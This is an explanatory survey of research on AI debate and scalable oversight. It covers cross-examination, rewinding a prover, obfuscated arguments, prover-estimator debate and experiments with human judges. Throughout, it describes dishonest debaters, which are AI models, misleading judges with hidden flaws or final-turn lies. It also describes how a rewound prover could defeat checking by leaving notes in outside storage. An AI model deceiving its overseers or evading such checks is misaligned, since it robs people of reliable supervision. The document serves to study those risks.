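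Another substitute uses teams of two, in which each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed what he meant by an earlier statement, Bob's partner reads the debate up to that statement and answers the same question Bob did. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate.

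Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the team version when they described it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a debater who is less than 50% likely to convince the judge should make the accusation whether or not it is true. Another reader suggested asking yes-or-no questions and having a team lose immediately if its two members disagree. But an opponent could then ask a question so obscure that two honest people would answer differently.

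Barnes and Christiano also screened their judges, because they found that many online workers were inattentive or reasoned poorly. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five reasoning questions on a short test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which showed that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

This work was small and informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it. The case for cross-examination rested on theory and several examples that seemed promising, rather than on a large comparison of win rates with and without it. Later research has partly moved away from cross-examination. Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol designed for debaters with limited computing time, has no counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination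 as an open problem.

### Rewinding a model

With software, whoever runs the model can save its state and restore it later. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this to question a single prover with no opponent. Like Chen and colleagues, they require the computation to be robust to changes in up to a fraction ε of the human answers. The protocol has four steps:

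1. The prover runs the computation and records every intermediate value, including the human answers. An error-correcting code turns this record into a longer string, which the prover keeps.
2. The judge, which can be a program, asks for one symbol of the string at a time. Before each question, it rewinds the prover to the moment when the prover fixed the string.
3. The judge uses these symbols to check that the record leads to the claimed result.
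4. The judge picks about 1.8/ε of the human answers at random, recovers them from the string and checks them against human judgement.

Rewinding stops the prover from adjusting each symbol to fit the ones it has already given. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the replies are equivalent to a fixed string. In the most efficient protocol of Chen and colleagues, a cryptographic fingerprint holds the prover to a fixed string instead. Rewinding needs no cryptography, so it also works against a prover with unlimited computing power.

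If ε is 1 per cent, one run checks 180 human answers and accepts a false result at most a third of the time. Thirteen runs reduce that chance to less than one in a million but require 2,340 checks. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The judge must first read the circuit once, but after that its work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on ε. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size.

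Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the 2018 pixel game of Irving and colleagues. They trained an image classifier like the judge in that game, which identifies a handwritten digit from six inked pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its verdicts matched a proposed digit. The classifier replaced human judgement. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The table gives medians over about 50 images, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

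| Sets of pixels | Classifier verdicts checked | Judge's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of checks hardly changed as the computation grew, because the chosen images made the result very robust. It typically stayed the same even if about 30 per cent of the verdicts changed. If ε were 1 per cent, the same certainty would take about 2,800 checks. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy enough to do without a prover, since the judge could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many verdicts itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more than count the verdicts.

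In a second test, on an ordinary computation with no human answers, their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as that of Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system. The gain comes partly from skipping the cryptography and partly from using a lower level of security, which is enough because the prover can't retry in private. A cheating prover in a system like Flock can try again offline until it succeeds by chance, but a rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, while the judge watches.

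Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding is as powerful as questioning several provers in separate rooms, so it can also verify answers to any problem in NEXP. But rewinding can catch lies much more often. If a protocol asks a rewound prover 100 questions and catches a lie at least two thirds of the time, the standard conversion to two separate provers guarantees only a 0.7 per cent chance of catching it, because the second prover answers just one of the 100 questions. The NEXP result doesn't carry over to human judgement, which is why the protocol needs robustness.

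The guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere that rewinding doesn't reset. For example, a model that could write to an outside file could leave a note about the judge's first question and read it before answering the second. The tests also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, but a real model's state would have to be loaded back into memory before every question.

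## Debaters who lack the time to find a flaw

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows which step of an argument to question, but sometimes the debater knows only that the conclusion is false. In their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano kept seeing long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They named this the obfuscated argument problem in 2020 and had no solution.

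### A number with hidden factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, apart from the number itself. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably identify a false claim each time Alice split a range, he could factor the number, but nobody knows a practical way to do that.

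In the halving protocol, Bob always knows which half to dispute because he can run the computation and compare his midpoint with Alice's. Here he has nothing to compare her claims with.

Bob can also argue his own case by proving that the test works. He claims that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies that the test is always right when it calls a number composite. Alice can answer, as Bob did, that one of the two steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which. As the judge looks deeper into either argument, one debater keeps saying that each step is correct, and the other keeps saying that it has a small chance of being wrong. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument turns out to be correct, and so does almost every step in Alice's.

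Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. Alice's failure to find an error is then good evidence that his proof is sound, but his failure to find a factor is no evidence for her claim.

### The same problem in physics

That way out was not available in physics, where Barnes and Christiano believed that, for every question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could produce an argument they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. In a debate about a ball on a string attached to a pole, a reader noticed that the honest debater's probabilities spread the doubt evenly over the parts of the opponent's argument, as if the debater knew only that the conclusion was false. Nothing at the early branches showed which half contained the mistake,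 and finding it seemed to require examining every step.

Honest arguments looked similar once the debaters spelled them out for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two of them as trees, and each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. In the steps simple enough to judge, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, 100 per cent against 96. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics. In a puzzle about three icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one particular step. To repair that step, the debater would have had to go back and account for gravity and the buoyancy of both water and air.

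Experts often reach an answer by intuition and then have to construct a separate argument for people who don't share that intuition. A rule against arguments that don't match how the debater reached the conclusion would exclude these honest arguments. Rejecting long arguments in which every step matters would also exclude many honest ones.

A reader suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument was of this kind. But his reasons may be hard to defend. After solving hundreds of physics problems, he may feel that her approach makes things messy, but he can't prove that to a judge who has solved none. Michael and colleagues did not observe this problem in their debates about stories, where a quotation can often settle a dispute.

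### Checking steps at random

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. A debater who can locate the false step needs only one challenge. If nobody can locate it, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of catching the error, and would need to check 500 for an even chance.

The judge also learns very little from ten correct steps. A judge who at first thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one false step would now be 50.3 per cent confident that it was sound.

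Adding rounds doesn't help. Ten rounds of halving reduce 1,000 steps to one, but if Bob has to guess which half is wrong each time, he will reach the false step in about one debate in 1,000, which is no better than checking one step at random.

Random checks work much better when a few errors would not change the conclusion, as in the robust computations of Chen and colleagues. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

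### What debaters in P can establish

With debaters that have unlimited computing power, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP if cross-examination is allowed. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check in polynomial time. It differs from NP only in that the judge can toss coins and has a small chance of error.

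A debater with polynomial time can be sure of finding a hidden flaw only by checking the argument step by step, so the argument can have at most polynomial length. Debaters could write out an argument of that length in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step without a debate. Obfuscated arguments undermine the original hope that debaters could guide a judge through arguments far too large to write down.

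The restriction also matters outside complexity theory. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer, but they are much less often able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson can check at every step.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this restriction in 2023 and asked how little work a judge would need to do within it. In their method, doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the judge must do far less work than the debaters.

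The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. It works like the pointing protocol, except that Alice also writes down the answers she expects people to give, and the judge may have to ask a person about the disputed step. Alice can no longer rely on a flaw being hard to find, because Bob has time to read everything. If her argument has 1,000 steps, he checks all of them and sends one to the judge. Alice can't use her argument about RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a check for every possible factor, and there are more of those than atoms in the universe.

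The debaters predict human answers from what they have learned, so during training people spend time only on the judge's questions. Once the models are in use, nobody has to answer questions, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

When people's answers vary, the debaters use the step-by-step protocol for human raters. Alice states a probability at each step, and Bob can stop the debate to dispute it. Alice then loses if the raters' share of "yes" answers differs from her probability by at least 1/(600*K*), where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to such errors.

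The debaters draw each bit of the computation at random, using Alice's probability that the bit is 1. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise. Neither debater can bias the computation towards a favourable outcome, because the result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

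Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The debaters must leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. Alice leaves one out and says that 75 per cent of people would see such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks people about that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75 per cent, which for *K* = 1 means within about 0.17 percentage points. Measuring an opinion that precisely takes millions of answers.

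A computation meets the condition on *K*, called being *K*-Lipschitz, if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final "yes" by less than *K* times δ. Suppose the review covers 101 studies. If the answer depends on whether a majority pass, and people would accept each study with a probability of 55 per cent, *K* is about 7. If all the studies have to pass, and each is almost certain to, *K* is about 101. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*², so the second case needs about 200 times as many as the first.

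In the table, *T* is the number of steps in the computation and *ℓ* is the length of a question to a person. The table omits constant factors.

| | People always agree | People's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | *T* log *T* | *K*²*T* log *T* |
| Judge's computing time | *ℓ* log *T* | *K*² + *ℓ* log *T* |
| Human answers | a fixed number | *K*² |

*K* can be as large as *T*, and the judge saves nothing once *K* reaches about the square root of *T*. When Alice also has to come up with a solution, such as a research plan, these figures cover only the work of defending it.

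### When the argument is too long to write out

A model may have learned shortcuts that people can't check directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that answers a question quickly, even though the argument a person could check is as long as all the data the model was trained on. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't help here, because one debater, Alice, would have to write out that whole argument.

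She could instead write a short argument in her own terms and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the short argument has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can check, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the original problem returns if one step of the short argument is false and neither debater knows which, because Bob then has to ask her to expand them all.

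The same post suggests that Bob could test Alice on related problems whose answers he already knows. In the RSA-2048 debate, he could multiply two large primes and ask her which range contains a factor of the product. If she can't tell, the judge has no reason to believe her claims about the ranges for RSA-2048. This approach works only if Bob can construct a suitable problem, and it fails for some kinds of question.

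### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and Alice has to say where his estimates are wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the false step.

Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and bets that 90 per cent is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. If she knew which claim was false, she could profit by betting against it, but that bet would show the judge where the flaw is.

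Bob can also say how the claims are related. Suppose Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor of RSA-2048 into two ranges and claims that neither contains it. Bob gives each claim a 50% chance of being true and adds that exactly one of them is false. His answer implies that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and Alice can't show that either estimate is wrong unless she knows which range contains the factor.

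*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the full rules, with a theorem that a revision in July 2026 corrected:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into *q* smaller ones.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, which determines whether the current claim counts as true (1) or false (0).
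4. If Alice said "too low", she gains this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the opposite, and if she said "about right", she gains nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

For example, Bob might say that a false claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, but give its parts probabilities that imply only 60 per cent. If Alice says that 90 is too high, she gains 0.3 on average. Bob can avoid this loss by misstating the probabilities of the parts as well, but then Alice can pursue one of those errors, and in the last round he faces a human judgement that he can't adjust.

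The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round, so catching Bob late makes up for Alice's earlier losses. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the rewards are multiplied by 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Alice also receives 1/256 at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. If both debaters are honest, this is all she earns.

### Stability and the theorem

ρ measures how much small errors can grow. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the larger claim is wrong with probability at most ρε.

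Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug support its effectiveness, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. If these are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25 per cent chance of being discredited, but the majority is certain to fall, so ρ is 4. If all the studies agreed, ρ would be about 2. If a claim needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each part can make it certain that one of them is wrong.

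The first half of the theorem guarantees a minimum reward for honesty. It requires that Alice can correctly answer every claim that might come up and that her splits are ρ-stable. If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) whatever strategy Bob uses, where *d* is the number of splits.

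The second half limits what a dishonest Alice can earn, and it doesn't depend on stability. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η can be as small as the designer likes. A smaller η requires more work from Bob, whose circuit has a size proportional to *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/η² for a question of length *n* and can call on Alice's own abilities at every gate. If Alice always answers wrongly, she earns at most η.

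The proof constructs Bob's reply by first giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice could profit by betting against these probabilities, the proof adjusts them towards the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, she can't tell Bob's probabilities from the correct answers well enough to profit, a property called indistinguishability. The adjustments use the correct answers, which nobody has during training, so the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to train him. Alice's profit is also limited only on average over many questions, so she may still get away with a lie on some of them.

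Bob's work grows quickly with the number of smaller claims in each split. The factor *q*2^(3*q*) is 128 for two claims, about 164,000 for five and almost 11 billion for ten. Splitting claims into fewer parts reduces this factor but takes more rounds, and each round divides the honest reward by ρ.

Suppose the 1,000-step argument has three levels, with ten claims in each split. Training then needs a number of debates roughly proportional to ρ³ before it can reward honesty noticeably more than lying. ρ³ is 8 when ρ is 2, 64 when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. When ρ is 10, the protocol is no better than picking a step at random. Holland and colleagues showed that more rounds also let a debater convey more information unrelated to the verdict.

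### Which arguments each method can handle

The table assumes that people can check the smallest steps of every argument, and that Alice can answer every claim in her true arguments.

| Alice's argument | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| False, short enough to write out | Bob reads it and finds the flaw | She earns almost nothing on average |
| False, too long to write out | She can't present it | She earns almost nothing on average |
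| False, too long to write out, with a flaw that only she can find | She can't present it | She may win |
| True, too long to write out, with plenty of independent evidence | She can't present it | She earns the honest reward |
| True, too long to write out, with every step essential | She can't present it | Her reward is too small to be useful in training |

Barnes objected to the protocol in the last row when *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented its first version. She wrote that it did not solve the examples from 2020. In her view, a judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was to do this without rejecting honest arguments that looked the same. She added that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can add up, including proofs that need every step to be correct. The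 corrected theorem covers such arguments if ρ is as large as *q*, but the honest reward then shrinks as quickly as the chance of finding a flaw at random.

Supporting each claim with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority can make an argument more stable. This works only if the pieces are independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Three studies that rely on the same faulty data may all be wrong, and a judge who counts them as independent could accept a false claim. For mathematical claims, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring proofs that a computer can check and leaving only the less precise claims to the debate.

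Barnes thought that obfuscated arguments might be rare. The honest debaters in her experiments might have won more often if they had relied on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would know where any flaw was. In the RSA-2048 debate, they would know this for the short proof but not for the search for factors.

The row about a flaw that only Alice can find comes from a reader's question. Irving replied that the two debaters must have the same heuristics, for example because they are copies of one model. A stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob couldn't assess. Another reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as believing anything that sounds positive. Irving agreed this was a serious problem, because even checking the entire argument would then give wrong results.

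### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator in debates over questions about long passages. The models had one billion parameters, or three or eight billion in later runs, and stronger models judged whether the claims were true. Training barely changed the prover, whose average reward stayed mostly negative in the one-billion-parameter run, and the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 per cent. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter models, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones. The estimator could read the passage but gave every claim a probability close to 50 per cent.

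Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. The models' size is at least as plausible an explanation, since the incentives can't work if the prover is unable to divide a claim sensibly. The experiment also departed from the protocol by training the estimator to match the stronger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory it competes with the prover for reward.

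Guan and Hou don't think their results refute prover-estimator debate. They kept the debates shallow to save computing time and did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they could not test whether the protocol stops obfuscation. In 2025, Irving had similarly written that experiments since the original debate paper were too small to detect the problem. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and requiring them to be right almost every time.

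## Reading time, turns and stopping rules with human judges

Judges need time to study a debate closely, and most experiments with people limit that time. Experimenters have set a target, like the OpenAI team's ten minutes, capped the time for reading the source text, fixed the number of turns, or deducted points from the judge's score for every extra round.

### Ninety seconds with the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave each side one turn. Their difficult questions about stories of around 5,000 words came from QuALITY, which Michael and colleagues also used later. Hired writers argued for a correct or an incorrect answer in up to 500 characters and backed each argument with one to three excerpts. The two arguments didn't respond to each other.

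The judges were 194 online workers. They could open the story for only 90 seconds, after which the story and the arguments disappeared and they had 30 seconds to answer. Workers were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone and 73.3 per cent when they also had the excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts brought no further gain, with accuracy at 71.7 per cent. These figures cover about half of the questions, but the three conditions ranked in the same order on the other half.

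Many workers probably didn't read the arguments. The median worker took 54 seconds with only the excerpts and 57 seconds with the excerpts and arguments. Two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, which most people couldn't read in the extra three seconds. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments for some or all of the experiment.

More time would probably not have changed this. In a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy, and in the main experiment most workers answered before the time limit. The pay may explain why, since workers earned more by hurrying. They received 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, or about 44 cents a minute at the usual speed and accuracy. Spending another half minute on a question cost a worker about 22 cents in earnings from the next one, so it paid only if it raised the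 chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points.

The workers also slightly preferred longer arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of workers who chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points. Correct and incorrect arguments were equally long on average, so neither side gained from this preference, but a debater with a looser word limit could exploit it.

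### An added counter-argument

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let the sides answer each other by hiring ten new writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also replaced the hurried online workers with 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment with access to the story. Each judge answered once after reading the arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments. For comparison, the judges answered other questions with only the story and the excerpts.

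The judges could abstain, and the bonuses made it worth answering only above a certain confidence. The table shows the share of correct answers, with abstentions counted in the total.

| What the judge saw | Worth answering if | First judgment | Second judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and excerpts | 60% sure | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 60% sure | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Story and excerpts | 75% sure | 63.3% | 66.7% |
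| Story, excerpts and arguments | 75% sure | 60.6% | 64.7% |

At the lower threshold, the counter-arguments made no difference. At the higher one, accuracy rose by 4.1 points after the counter-arguments, but it also rose by 3.4 points for judges who saw only the extra excerpts, so the counter-arguments themselves can't have contributed much.

A lack of time is an unlikely explanation. In the pilot, the better judges typically took 56 seconds to read the counter-arguments and decide, far below the five-minute limit. The writers also did what they were asked to do. When team members checked a sample of the counter-arguments, at least 85 per cent clearly responded to the argument they attacked.

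The design removed one of the main reasons to expect debate to work, which is that debaters who mislead the judge have to worry about an opponent pointing it out. The first set of writers finished before the second set started and had no reason to expect a rebuttal. The second set wrote the counter-arguments, which came last, so they didn't have to worry about a rebuttal either.

### When the judge decides how long to go on

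Michael and colleagues changed several of these conditions at once. Their judges saw only the lines that debaters quoted, could question both debaters, and could continue for as many rounds as they liked. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of a university debating team.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and in 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in 25. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5 per cent.

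Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5 per cent against 5.8 per cent. Judges saved less reading than the difference in rounds suggests, because two debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters per round and a consultant about 1,000. A typical debate came to roughly 3,600 characters and a typical consultancy to 4,000.

One story shows why a judge who hears no opposing debater may need so many rounds. In it, a Russian spy, Pashkov, sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The judge has to decide whether Pashkov wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own plot. The second answer is correct. In the consultancy, the consultant argued for the first answer, quoting Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge asked for evidence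 on the other side, then for the first 500 characters of the story, then for the last 500. After 11 speeches from the consultant, the judge suspected that something was missing, but still gave the wrong answer with 60 per cent confidence.

In the debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the later scene in which the police find the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. Pashkov had taken it from their table and planted it in the car. The judge needed three rounds and finished 99 per cent sure of the correct answer. Michael and colleagues chose this pair of transcripts to illustrate the difference, so it isn't typical. In another consultancy, the judge reached the correct answer by repeatedly asking for the text between the quoted lines.

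Extra rounds help only if the debaters have something new to show. When GPT-4 debated in place of people, 35 per cent of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters. Debates with GPT-4 lasted an average of 3.8 rounds, and the judges learned almost nothing per round.

### The price of another round

A judge with unlimited rounds could ask for the whole story, line by line. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the formula

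score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at once scores 0. One who declares both answers equally likely and leaves scores −1. Being 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer scores −6.6, so bluffing is a bad idea. The judges were paid by the hour, but competed for a place on a leaderboard.

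The formula tells a calibrated judge when to stop. (A judge is calibrated if answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time.) Before the deduction for rounds, such a judge can expect the following score:

| Confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.47 |
| 95% | −0.29 |
| 96% | −0.24 |
| 99% | −0.08 |

A judge who goes from 90 to 95 per cent confidence gains 0.18 bits, more than three times the 0.05 penalty for another round. Going from 95 to 96 per cent adds only 0.04, so a judge who expects no more than that should stop. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 because a judge at 90 per cent would still gain from a round that added two percentage points of confidence.

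But a judge can't know in advance that the next round will raise confidence. It may instead expose a lie and reverse the verdict, and this possibility is a large part of the round's value. Suppose a judge is 95 per cent sure of Alice's answer and Bob can speak once more. If the answer is false, Bob has an even chance of proving it. The judge will probably hear nothing decisive and end up 97 per cent sure, but has a small chance of learning that Alice was wrong. The round yields 0.12 bits on average, so the judge should continue. If Bob had only a one in five chance of proving the lie, the round would yield slightly less than 0.05 bits and the judge should stop.

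The calculation also assumes that the judge's confidence is justified. When judges in the human debates were at least 95 per cent confident, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. A judge who reports 95 per cent with that accuracy expects a score of −0.29 but averages −0.58. Overconfident judges therefore underestimate what they could gain from another round, and stop too soon.

The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by declaring a tie at the start.

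Longer debates did not reduce the debaters' scores. Michael and colleagues worried that with a length penalty, a debater who expected to lose would try to lose faster, perhaps by making a worse argument.

### Verdicts that came too soon

Judges made about 24 mistakes in the 154 debates. In 25 per cent of these (about six debates), the judge had stopped after one round, and in another 8 per cent (about two), the judge had stopped immediately after switching to the other answer. The figures for mistaken verdicts in consultancies were 8 and 4 per cent. These percentages don't show how risky it is to stop early, because they leave out any judges who stopped early and were right.

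In the debate about Pashkov, the judge was 70 per cent sure of the wrong answer after the first round, having missed that the honest debater's quotation mentioned arms. The judge continued, noticed the error and finished with a score of about −0.11.

The other debate was about a story that opens with a man named Robert killing a scientist. The judge had to decide whether Robert felt emotion about the killing or was ruled by cold logic. The honest debater quoted a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted a speech in which Robert calls himself "a being of logic". After one round this judge, too, was 70 per cent sure of the wrong answer, but ended the debate because there was "likely to be no follow up". The score was −1.74. A second round would have let the honest debater point out that the story jumps back in time after its opening. Robert makes the speech before he sheds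 the tear, so the speech can't show that he felt nothing at the killing.

By the scoring rule, the second judge should have continued if another round was likely to raise confidence from 70 to 74 per cent. Michael and colleagues suspect that judging another round took time and effort that their formula left out, so the real penalty for continuing was higher than 0.05. They suggest larger rewards for being right, or a rule that the judge must wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. The waiting rule seems safer because it doesn't depend on how the judge feels about the extra work, though it would add a round to many debates in which the judge was already likely to reach the right verdict.

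Letting the debaters decide when to stop worked worse. In early trials, the judge stayed silent and the debate ended when both debaters agreed. Honest debaters often agreed too early, because they knew the story and overestimated how clear their case was to someone who didn't. Judges also had basic misunderstandings that neither debater knew to correct.

### A known last turn

If both sides know which message is the last, its author can mislead the judge without fear of a reply. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters should therefore always think another round is possible. They think the pressure of a possible reply may be one reason their debates helped judges, while the one- and two-turn debates of Parrish and colleagues did not.

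Their scoring rule gives each debater the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally assigns to that debater's answer. Suppose the judge starts at 50 per cent, and a lie would raise the probability of the liar's answer to 70 per cent if nobody replied, but a reply would cut it to 20 per cent. In a message that both sides know is the last, the liar is certain to gain 0.49. If another round follows and the opponent exposes the lie, the liar loses 1.32. The liar therefore loses on average if the chance of another round is more than 27 per cent.

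Even a modest chance of a reply can deter a lie, but only if the judge punishes exposed lies. If exposure cut the probability only to 40 per cent, deterring the lie would require at least a 60 per cent chance of another round. The chance of a reply doesn't deter a lie that the opponent can't refute.

An open-ended debate can still have some of the effects of a fixed last turn. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges stated their current probabilities after every round, and the debaters could see them. A debater who saw the judge reach 95 per cent could guess that the end was near. After the opening statements, the debaters also spoke in a fixed order within each round, so the same debater always had the last word before the judge chose whether to continue. Random assignment to the two positions keeps the speaking order from favouring honest debaters overall, but the order may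 still decide individual debates.

If both debaters write their last messages at the same time, neither has the last word, but each can make a new false claim that the other can't answer. A judge could reduce the harm from a fixed ending by discounting any claim that first appears in the final round, as long as the judge could tell new claims from replies to earlier points.

### Three short turns

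Two experiments suggest that human judges can benefit from debates with fixed endings. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19 for exactly three rounds. The 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, could question the debaters after each round. A session took about 11 minutes.

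Judges were right 63.2 per cent of the time before a debate and 70.1 per cent after it. With a consultant, their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The difference came mostly from judges with mainstream views, who abandoned correct answers in 22.9 per cent of their consultancies and 8.6 per cent of their debates. For sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

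The second experiment, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), had tighter limits. Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, a limit meant to hold the judge's attention. Both sides wrote their turns at the same time in each round. Judges read the finished transcript, at most 600 words, and could not ask questions or consult a source.

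The five experiments collected 507 human judgments. The main comparison is between 92 people who each judged one debate and 80 who questioned a consultant instead. Of the debate judges, 41.3 per cent had the right answer before reading the debate and 57.6 per cent had it afterwards, with 19 switching to the right answer and four switching away from it. Among the consultancy judges, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it. The consultancy judges nevertheless became more confident than the debate judges did.

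The 16-point gain needs some caution because the debate group began well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final accuracies differ by nine points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The counts of misled judges are stronger evidence. Both protocols corrected about a fifth of all judges, but consultants misled more than a fifth, while debates misled hardly any.

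In another of the five experiments, small groups of judges spent three to ten minutes discussing the debate they had read. This didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

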